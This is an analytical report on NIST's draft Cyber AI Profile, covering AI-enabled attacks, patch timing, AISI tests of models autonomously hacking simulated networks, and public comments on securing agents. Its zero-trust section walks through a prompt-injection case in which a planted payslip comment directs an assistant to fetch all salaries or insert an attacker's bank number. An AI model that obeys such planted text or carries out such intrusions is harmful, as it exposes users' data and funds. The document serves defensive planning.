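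GAO highlights two attacks from 2026 described in industry reports. In one, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February. The attacker reportedly got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. These devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AI gave the attacker a much wider reach, but the method was old, and multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped it.

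### Malware that attackers test in advance

Traditional antivirus software looks for code that matches known malware, so it can miss a version that is different enough. In the other attack GAO highlights, reported in June, the attackers tried to exploit this weakness systematically. Investigators found a testing laboratory in which AI agents collected new techniques from security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results.

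The retailer uses the same kind of off-the-shelf products, so it should assume that some malware will get past them. PR.PS-04 recommends continuous monitoring and logging to identify new patterns. Even unfamiliar malware has to act to cause harm, and the retailer can set an alarm for actions such as copying thousands of customer records at night.

It can also set traps. One of its two security staff creates an account that nobody has any reason to use, and any attempt to log in raises an alarm. This takes about an hour and causes very few false alarms. Attackers can't practise against a trap they don't know about, as they could against a security product they had bought.

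### What AI agents can now do to a network

AI agents have become much better at carrying out whole attacks since NIST published the draft. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI says the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

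By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much harder network. It has stronger security controls, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

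Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which are active in the public versions
- nobody was defending the network
- a setup error gave the models extra access at the start

The test therefore doesn't show how often these models would get into a monitored network, or how well they would do without the extra access. But the speed is a problem for the retailer. If an attack as fast as the quickest run began at 6 p.m., after the security staff had gone home, it would be over by 11:18 p.m.

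The safeguards on public models help only while attackers lack an equally capable model without safeguards. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. AISI cautions that the smaller gap doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

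Tests on real products had more mixed results. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model attacked real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The most difficult targets held out, but success at every other level at least doubled from one model to the next.

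AISI also tracks how quickly models are improving at cybersecurity by measuring the length of the tasks they can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have exceeded that projection. The general advice for GV.RM-02 is to re-evaluate risk tolerance frequently. An annual review would leave the retailer planning for much weaker attackers than it faces.

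Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's test by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

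### Which flaws to fix first

Megas and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to discover new software flaws as well as exploit known ones (ID.RA-04). The retailer can't fix every flaw at once, so it has to decide which to fix first.

Suppose 100,000 new flaws become public in a year and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, or 1,400. Attackers aren't known to have used the other 98,600. But the number exploited can rise even if the percentage stays low. If the number of new flaws doubled and the share stayed the same, attackers would exploit 2,800. These counts also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed and flaws that attackers will start using later.

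The retailer runs only a small fraction of the affected products. Suppose 180 new flaws a month affect its software. At 1.4%, attackers would use two or three of them. The real number may be higher, because attackers prefer widely used products and those are what a retailer tends to buy. Nobody can say in advance which two or three they will be, so the retailer asks three questions about each flaw:

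| Where the flaw is | Are attackers using it? | Can they reach it from the internet? | What would they gain? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-login system | Yes | Yes | A way into the whole network | Two days, and switched off until then |
| Warehouse database | Yes | No | Stock records and supplier accounts | Two days |
| Website's payment page | No | Yes | Customers' card details | One week |
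| Meeting-room screen | No | No | Very little | Next monthly Sunday |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a free list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps answer the first question. The retailer can answer the second only if it has an inventory of its systems. Somebody who knows the business has to answer the third, because a scanner can't detect that the warehouse database also holds supplier accounts.

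If attackers are already exploiting three of the 180 flaws and another 20 are on internet-facing systems, the retailer has 23 urgent patches a month and can leave the other 157 until Sunday. It should check the list of exploited flaws every day, because a flaw can become urgent overnight. The list is incomplete, so flaws on internet-facing systems get a one-week deadline even when there are no known attacks.

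The Profile doesn't set deadlines like these. Under ID.RA-01, it says only that attacks with AI require organisations to find and fix flaws faster than under previous policy. A company that cut its patching time from 90 days to 80 would satisfy that wording.

### When attacks begin before the patch

A monthly patching cycle works best when attackers need weeks to exploit a newly published flaw. If AI shortens that to days, the same cycle leaves the retailer exposed for much longer.

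Suppose the software maker publishes the flaw and its patch on the same day, which is equally likely to be any day in the retailer's cycle. If the cycle lasts *c* days and attacks begin *d* days after publication, the retailer is exposed for an average of (*c* − *d*)² ÷ 2*c* days, as long as *d* is less than *c*. The table compares a 30-day cycle with a weekly one. Its last column keeps the 30-day cycle but adds an urgent patch two days after attacks begin.

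| Attacks begin after | Chance that they begin before the monthly patch | Days exposed, monthly | Days exposed, weekly | Days exposed, monthly plus urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 33% | 1.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 days | 83% | 10.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 day | 97% | 14.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

If the retailer keeps patching monthly and attackers go from needing 20 days to needing one, its exposure grows about eightfold. Weekly patching is better than urgent patching when attackers need five days, but it interrupts the shops' systems four times as often as monthly patching. Urgent patching is better when attackers need only one day, and it affects only a few flaws a month. The retailer chooses urgent patching and keeps its monthly Sunday for everything else.

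These figures make urgent patching look more effective than it would be, because they are calculated as if the retailer learns of attacks on the day they begin. They also measure exposure rather than break-ins. An exposed system is safe if no one attacks it, but AI makes that less likely by letting more people attack more targets.

Suppose attackers start using a flaw in the remote-login system on the 10th of the month, about three weeks before the next patching Sunday. The retailer has two options that are better than waiting. It can install the patch that evening, which stops remote work for two hours and may cause a fault that nobody has tested for. Or it can switch the system off for two days while it tests the patch, which means staff who work from home have to come in.

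Installing the patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so the security staff search the logs for unfamiliar logins made since the flaw became public and reset the passwords of everyone who used the system in that time. If attackers found the flaw before the software maker did, there is no patch, and the retailer has to restrict access to the system, watch it closely and rely on its other defences.

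### Whether basic security is enough

One view is that AI attackers mostly succeed where basic security is missing, so organisations should concentrate on the basics. GAO's February case fits this, and one of GAO's policy options is to improve the use of fundamental practices. If attackers use only a small share of known flaws, fixing that share quickly would also avoid much of the danger.

No one knows how many attacks carried out with AI basic security stops. GAO's two cases aren't a representative sample, and in the June case the attackers were working to defeat a basic defence. Basic security plausibly stops most attacks, since most attackers look for easy targets, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it does.

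The other view is that response times have to change, and the AISI test is the best evidence for it. Zero Energy had stronger controls than AISI's earlier network, but with nobody there to respond, those controls failed in every completed run. The models' extra access weakens this evidence, but controls are generally better at delaying a capable attacker than at stopping one permanently. The delay is useful only if a person or software responds before it ends.

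The two views are compatible, and Megas and colleagues include both. Under ID.RA-06, they reason that AI increases the risk but doesn't change which controls an organisation needs. Under ID.RA-01, they say that organisations have to fix flaws faster. For the retailer, this means keeping the familiar safeguards and setting much shorter deadlines for using them.

With a limited budget, the retailer should start with multi-factor authentication, which is cheap and would probably have stopped the February attack. The two-day rule for flaws that attackers are using comes next. After that, it needs a way to respond at night. It could pay an outside firm to watch its alarms, but it can also follow the Thwart advice for RS.MA-04, which is to block or isolate systems automatically. The retailer does this only outside opening hours, when disconnecting a healthy till by mistake would lose almost no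 sales. During the day, the same mistake would lose sales, and an employee is there to make the decision.

The retailer should also give backups more attention than the draft does, which gives PR.DS-11, the subcategory on backups, a priority of only 3 under Thwart. An attacker who can take over a network in one night may leave the retailer unable to reopen its shops that week unless it has a recent backup that the attacker couldn't reach.

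## What commenters asked for and how NIST proposes to revise the draft

Commenters on the December draft pointed out many of the gaps that the payroll company, the hospital group and the retailer had to fill for themselves. NIST received more than 1,400 comments and in spring 2026 published proposals to address the main ones. The proposals would add a good deal about agents, but NIST has not yet published a draft that adopts them.

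### What NIST asked and who answered

Megas and colleagues asked reviewers nine sets of questions about the draft. They asked how organisations would use the Profile, whether its topics were enough for setting priorities, and whether the Focus Area descriptions missed anything. Other questions covered where current practice falls short of what AI needs, which references and glossary terms to add, and which formats would be useful.

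None of these questions mentions agents, but NIST reports that it received a significant number of comments on agents and on zero trust, many of which suggested substantial changes.

According to NIST, the 1,400 comments include remarks made at the January workshop as well as written submissions. Far fewer than 1,400 people and organisations probably took part, since one commenter could make many comments. Rasmussen alone covered 23 Subcategories in one email. The best-known submissions come from industry groups, which represent technology companies more than the hospitals and small firms that buy from them.

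Participants at the workshop could join a discussion of one Focus Area or of the control overlays (NIST, *Cyber AI Workshop #2 Agenda*, 2026). They supported the Profile but said that agents may need special treatment under all three Focus Areas, with more examples. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which NIST released in August as IR 8607, summarises the discussion. Its themes include governance, the ways attackers can reach AI systems, consistent terms, and whether the Profile can stay stable over time.

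### What the main commenters wanted

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an initiative of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, asked NIST to define agents more clearly and to explain how to manage their risks under each of the six Functions. It was particularly concerned about identity. Agents increasingly call other agents with no person involved, and the Coalition argued that the draft doesn't address what this requires of identity systems or how to tell human users from AI ones. It also wanted more on monitoring AI after deployment, because updates and retraining can introduce new risks.

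The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, made more detailed requests. Inside Cyber Security's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks in CSF 2.0* (2026) reports that ITI wanted organisations to track delegation (who asked an agent to act and on what authority), watch for agents that act unusually fast, and protect sensitive data that agents exchange. One way to protect a bank account number, for example, is to replace it with a meaningless stand-in.

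ITI also asked NIST to treat the software around a model as part of the AI system, including agent controllers, memory stores and the code that enforces guardrails. In the payroll company's firewall incident, for example, the fault that let the change through was in the approval code, which an inventory of models alone would have left out.

The Hacking Policy Council, another of the Center's initiatives, focused more on people who find flaws. It supports vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw, along with bug bounties and protection for researchers who do authorised testing in good faith. Someone who finds that a line in a release note can make the payroll company's agent open a firewall needs a place to report it. The Council also wanted NIST to separate cybersecurity risks from problems such as bias and hallucination, because organisations find, fix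 and disclose the two kinds of problem differently.

Rasmussen, writing as an individual practitioner, gave a shorter list that includes several controls for agents. He would have a person validate certain tasks before an agent completes them, and would log every input, output, action and human override. He would also keep an alternative procedure ready so that a service never depends solely on AI. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, agreed that guidance based on the CSF has value.

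Several large AI developers gave their positions in response to CAISI's separate request for information on agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a roundup of those filings, reports that Google proposed benchmarks designed for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI flaws, similar to the existing catalogue for ordinary software. Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the incident definitions in federal information-security law and SP 800-61 don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The payroll company's on-call engineer had the same difficulty because the agent had used a valid key and a permitted command.

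Princeton argued in its filing that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%, and contrasted this with today's agents. If those figures mean the share of tasks an agent gets right, an agent that makes 150 changes a week would get about eight wrong each year at 99.9%, but only one about every 13 years at 99.999%.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, objected to checking agents one at a time, arguing that interactions between agents can cause harm even if every agent follows its rules. Suppose one agent restarts whichever server has the fewest users, while another moves users to whichever server is emptiest. The second agent could keep moving people onto the server that the first is about to restart. Customers would lose their work even though both agents would pass the payroll company's tests of identity,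 permissions and logging.

### Where the comments conflict

Workshop participants wanted more examples about agents, but also asked NIST to avoid guidance so specific that it would soon go out of date. NIST can satisfy both requests only by choosing examples that will last. Advice to give each agent its own identity, for example, will probably still be good in five years, while advice to use a particular token standard may be out of date.

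Commenters also disagreed about length. The Coalition and ITI asked for additions on many subjects, though the Coalition also warned against overburdening organisations that use agents. Rasmussen wanted most of the Profile removed. A large software company can assign staff to work through a longer document, but every addition makes the Profile harder to use for the dental software firm, which has one part-time security person.

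Commenters also disagreed about human checks. Workshop participants considered them critical for now, and Rasmussen included them in several entries. ITI wrote that an organisation running many models and agents may find manual validation "a significant challenge, if not impossible", and asked NIST to recognise that AI can help to check AI. The payroll company takes a middle position, in which engineers approve only the risky changes and ordinary code enforces the limits.

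The disagreement over scope is harder to settle. The Hacking Policy Council wants to separate problems such as bias and hallucinations from cybersecurity, while Rasmussen recommends testing for bias and managing data quality to reduce hallucinations. The Council's distinction suits a chatbot better than an agent, because an agent that invents a command may also run it. NIST could keep the distinction and still include hallucinations that lead an agent to take a security-relevant action.

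### Three ways to cover agents

NIST devoted most of its session on 5 May to agents. Commenters had made three kinds of request, for a separate section on agents, for agent-specific advice throughout the tables, or for changes only to selected rows. NIST turned each into an option:

| Option | What would change | NIST's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate section | A new section would describe agents' uses and risks, such as hijacked goals, insecure tools and misused privileges | Organisations could find it harder to apply alongside the tables |
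| 2. Every Subcategory | Each Focus Area would have considerations and examples about agents throughout the tables | This would give agents too much weight compared with other AI |
| 3. Selected Subcategories | NIST would add agent advice only where agents make a significant difference | Preferred |

NIST prefers the third option mainly because readers liked the existing structure and the Profile is meant to be technology-neutral. Agents also don't affect all 106 outcomes equally. To decide how much to add, NIST is considering whether a point applies to most agents or only to high-risk ones, whether it deserves primary emphasis or a brief example, and whether it differs enough from advice on other AI. By these criteria, keeping passwords out of prompts belongs in the main advice because it applies to nearly every agent, while a limit on an agent's spending is better as an example.

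For the session, NIST rewrote the row on identities, PR.AA-01, under the second and third options. The differences are larger than the descriptions suggest:

| Part of the row | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| General | Keeps the existing advice and adds least-privilege access to data, models and tools under a separate agent heading | Adds much the same advice to the existing text |
| Secure | Adds traceable identities, and storage of secrets in approved vaults instead of code, prompts or settings files | Adds only the words "including AI agents" to the sentence on traceability |
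| Defend | Agents watch for misuse of credentials and can revoke tokens or lock accounts automatically | Agents can take the same actions automatically |
| Thwart | Agents respond to AI attacks at machine speed | Standard practices apply, with agents responding at machine speed |

The preferred version drops the advice on secrets, the most practical addition in the Secure cell. The mock-ups are only illustrations, and NIST might put that advice in another row. But they show how easily an editor can reduce advice on agents to a few words when fitting it into a sentence about AI in general.

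Both versions also present automatic account lockouts without setting a minimum accuracy for the agent. At the hospital group, a mistaken lockout could keep a nurse out of patient records. The Thwart text would advise even organisations with no AI, such as the furniture retailer, to use agents as part of standard practice.

NIST's list of possible topics is much more useful than the mock-ups. NIST names 30 topics across the six Functions, and many address omissions in the December draft:

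| Function | Some of the advice NIST may add | What the December draft has under Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Define permitted autonomy and when a person must approve an action | GV.RR-02 leaves accountability for each organisation to decide |
| Identify | List every tool, plug-in and outside service an agent can use | ID.AM-02 has the stock phrase and a warning about hidden AI |
| Protect | Use short-lived keys, treat all outside content as untrusted, and check actions before tools run | PR.AA-02, PR.AA-03 and PR.AA-04 have only the stock phrase |
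| Detect | Log prompts, retrieved content, tool calls and approvals, and link actions to requests | PR.PS-04 gives model settings as its example |
| Respond | Prepare for prompt injection and unintended actions, and disable an agent's identity quickly | RS.MI-01 has the stock phrase and a reason for its rating |
| Recover | Reissue keys and test the agent again before restoring its access | RC.RP-05 has only the stock phrase |

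An organisation can use this list now to supplement the December tables. With it, the payroll company would have known to keep the text its agent read, without having to find that advice in the Defend column. But NIST offered the topics to support discussion, so an organisation shouldn't cite them as requirements of the Profile.

NIST polled attendees on the three options and on the topics, allowing up to three choices for each Function. The votes can show which topics attendees considered most urgent, but not which ones NIST can omit. Protect has eight topics, so an attendee who chose identity, short-lived keys and prompt injection had no vote left for restricting an agent's tools. The poll was anonymous and does not bind NIST.

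Option 3 is reasonable for a guide to all AI, but anyone responsible for an agent would have to look through 106 rows to find the relevant advice, and searching for "agent" would miss general advice that also applies. NIST could solve this with a two-page section that explains what is different about agents and lists the relevant rows. Options 1 and 3 are compatible, and a list of row numbers wouldn't disrupt the structure that readers liked.

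### Zero trust when one agent calls another

Commenters asked for more on zero trust, especially access that lasts only as long as a task, separation between parts of a network, and the boundaries between AI components. NIST agrees that these principles matter for agents. It says an organisation would keep verifying an agent's identity, check the security of the machine it runs on, and validate each action in context.

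The principle is easy to apply to one agent with one account. It becomes more complicated when an agent acts for a user and passes part of the work to another agent. Suppose the payroll company adds an assistant that answers clerks' questions and a records agent that looks things up in the pay database. The database holds records on 3,000 people. A clerk who is responsible for 200 of them asks why one person's March pay was too low. Under zero trust, the request could work like this:

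1. The clerk logs in, and the login system gives the assistant a ten-minute token to read that one person's record. The token names both the clerk and the assistant.
2. The assistant calls the records agent, and each proves its identity to the other.
3. The records agent exchanges the token for one that also carries its own name. The new token can't allow more than the old one.
4. The database checks the token, the clerk's current permissions and whether the records agent is running on an approved machine. It then returns the record.
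5. The log records all three identities and the original request.

The important rule is that permissions can only shrink along the chain. The database allows an action only if the clerk, the assistant, the records agent and this particular task all permit it:

| | Records within reach | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 200 | Read and change |
| Assistant | 3,000 | Read |
| Records agent | 3,000 | Read and change |
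| This task | 1 | Read |
| **Allowed** | **1** | **Read** |

In a simpler design, the database would trust the records agent because the agent is inside the company's network. An attacker could then plant a comment on the payslip telling the assistant to fetch everyone's salary. The assistant would pass on the request, and the records agent would have the access to fulfil it. With the five checks, the database would refuse the request because the token covers only one record.

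Zero trust doesn't solve the whole problem. The planted comment could still make the assistant give the clerk a false explanation of the one record it is allowed to read. If the clerk had asked the assistant to correct a bank account number, and the token allowed that change, an injection could supply the attacker's number even though every identity and permission was valid. The company would need a separate check, such as showing the clerk the exact number before it goes into the database.

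NIST again offered three options for zero trust: leave it to existing NIST publications, add a brief section, or add advice to selected Subcategories. It prefers the last, because the advice would then appear beside the outcome it supports. Candidate Subcategories include those on identity and access, platform and data security, continuous monitoring, and risk management. NIST can build on SP 1800-35, an earlier guide of its own that already links zero trust to the CSF.

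Advice in separate rows would work well for short-lived keys or network separation. It would work less well for explaining a chain of agents, because steps 1 to 5 involve identity, permissions, logging and database design all at once. An example that followed one request from the user to the data would help more than a sentence in each of five rows. NIST asked participants how zero trust might work differently with agents, but its proposal contains no such example.

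The NCCoE's identity project may supply one, since NIST lists linking users to the agents that act for them as an area of interest. But as Hogan Lovells points out, the project as proposed isn't meant to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. If a customer's agent contacted the payroll company's assistant, the company would still have to decide how to verify whom that agent represented.

### Who should do what

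The third session, on 12 May, was about usability. Commenters had asked NIST to separate the duties of organisations that develop AI from those of organisations that deploy it. NIST considered adding a matrix of shared responsibilities to the introduction, but it prefers to name roles in the tables. It would take four of them from its AI Risk Management Framework:

| Role | NIST's description, shortened | For the payroll company's patching agent |
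|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Create, select, train or test models | The supplier, and partly the company |
| AI deployers | Put the system into use and check that it works with existing systems and rules | The company's engineers |
| AI governance | Hold legal and management authority | The company's directors |
| End users | Use the system for a specific purpose | The same engineers |

If each Subcategory had a role, an organisation could show an auditor that someone was responsible for every activity. NIST acknowledges that matching its list to real jobs could be complicated, because roles vary between organisations, and that the labels could make the Profile seem more rigid than it is.

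These roles also don't clearly separate buyers from builders. The payroll company selects a model and tests each new version, so by NIST's description it does some of a developer's work, even though it has never trained a model. Rasmussen's two labels, for consumers and developers of AI, would be cruder but easier to use, because the company could hide every row that applied only to developers.

Neither scheme divides responsibility for a single control between two organisations. When the company asked its supplier to keep records after the firewall incident, both had work to do. Labelling the row about evidence "developer" and "deployer" wouldn't show which of them had to keep the model's input, or for how long, so the contract still has to specify that. NIST asked participants how organisations divide responsibility today and whether other parties share it, which suggests that NIST hasn't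 settled the question either.

### Supply chains and the AI bill of materials

Commenters considered the December advice on suppliers too general. They wanted it to cite specific standards and tools, and to have organisations document the origins of training data as rigorously as those of software. Some also asked for a worked example of a real attack through an AI supplier. NIST ruled this out of scope but will keep it in mind for future work.

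NIST prefers to cover the AI supply chain in a separate section, although a week earlier it argued that a separate section on agents would be hard to connect to the tables. It partly resolves this conflict in its slides, where it describes the supply chain option as a new section combined with more emphasis in the table rows. That arrangement is sensible and would suit agents too.

The new section would cover models, their providers, training data, hardware and supporting software, which are the main things an organisation buys. For agents, NIST should also carry over the point in GV.SC-01 that what an AI system reads while working is part of its supply chain.

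Commenters disagreed more sharply about an AI bill of materials, or AIBOM. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so a company can quickly check whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. An AIBOM would extend the list to models and data. Supporters said it would help auditors trace where a system came from. Opponents said the standards and tools are immature, and that the Profile should describe the outcome without requiring a particular method.

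NIST prefers to include the AIBOM as a supplement to software lists and to model cards and data cards, which are short documents describing a model or dataset. It would also publish a minimum set of contents for the AIBOM. The alternative is to leave the term out and rely on the lists and cards alone. NIST's provisional list of contents has 14 items, numbered up to 15 because number five is skipped. The table groups them by who could supply the information for the patching agent.

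| Who has the information | Items |
|---|---|
| Mostly the supplier | The model's version and provider; its design, training data and limitations; digital signatures; fingerprints or watermarks; checks that the running model is the right one; evidence for auditors, such as a hash of its weights |
| Mostly the payroll company | Standing prompts; documents the agent searches; search-database settings; outside AI services; the software package and environment in which the agent runs |
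| Either or both | Fine-tuning data; test data and results |

A company that rents a model can't easily verify the supplier's half of the list. A hash of the model's weights changes if anyone alters them, but the supplier holds the weights, so the payroll company can't calculate the hash and has to trust the supplier or an independent auditor. A valid signature would show who signed a model and that nobody had changed it since, but not whether it resists prompt injection.

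A larger gap for agents is that the list omits permissions. An AIBOM could correctly name the payroll company's model, prompts and services without showing that the agent can alter a firewall. Two agents with identical components could pose very different risks if only one can change settings and the other can just read them. The company therefore still needs its own inventory of commands and keys. NIST could add those to the minimum list, but the company shouldn't publish them, because they would also help an attacker.

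An AIBOM also goes out of date whenever the supplier changes the model or an engineer edits a prompt. Software could generate a new one after each change, but opponents consider the tools for this immature. NIST concedes that developing the list "may somewhat distract" from the Profile's purpose. NIST would probably do better to publish the list separately and refer to it in the Profile, so it can revise the list as tools improve.

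### A spreadsheet alongside the PDF

NIST's least controversial proposal is to release an Excel workbook with the PDF. Commenters wanted to sort and filter the tables, load them into other software and compare versions. NIST considered five layouts and prefers one with a sheet for each Focus Area, a sheet for general considerations and a combined sheet that shows everything.

The combined sheet would answer many complaints that the tables are hard to use. An organisation could filter the rows for one Focus Area or add columns for its own targets, owners and test dates. The sheet would not satisfy Rasmussen's request for a single guidance field, because it would still have separate columns for the three Focus Areas. A column marking the rows that matter most for agents would let readers find the scattered advice, but NIST's layouts don't include one.

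NIST plans to release the workbook only with the final Profile. It should release a trial version with the next draft, because people can judge a spreadsheet much better by using it than from pictures. Until then, the dental software firm could copy the rows it needs into its own spreadsheet in an afternoon.

### Whether the revisions can keep up with agents

NIST's proposals don't fully answer several objections. Its list of agent topics includes exercises in which testers attack the system, but not the disclosure policies or protection for researchers that the Hacking Policy Council wanted. ITI said its members struggle to see how NIST's many publications fit together, and the spring proposals don't include a guide to using them together. The proposals also don't include a way to test a group of agents together, which would be needed to address the Future of Life Institute's objection.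 Linking each agent's actions to requests from other agents would help investigators after an incident, but it wouldn't reveal in advance that two agents that each work as intended could disrupt each other.

NIST has made faster progress on other documents. The October practices on control incidents supply much of what Anthropic and Microsoft found missing. They don't change federal law or SP 800-61, but the next draft of the Profile could refer to them.

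NIST is developing the Profile slowly. Twenty-two months after the concept paper, it has yet to publish the initial public draft, and the roadmap it showed in May also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version. Rasmussen called the Profile "time perishable" and recommended revising it every two years. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete would grow about 34-fold in that time.

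Unique identities, narrow permissions and tested ways to stop agents will remain useful as models improve, and may become more important. Advice on which attacks to test, how fast to respond and how much to rely on a human reviewer will need to change more often. NIST could put the lasting advice in the Profile and the rest in the workbook, where it could revise a single row without reissuing a hundred pages. NIST notes that the workbook would allow for versions but hasn't proposed an update schedule.

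NIST has published no later decision. IR 8607 came out after the spring sessions but covers only the January workshop. When the next draft appears, readers can quickly check how NIST has treated agents by looking at the row on identities. If NIST has added only the words "including AI agents" to that row's Secure cell, people who run agents will still have to write most of the detail themselves.
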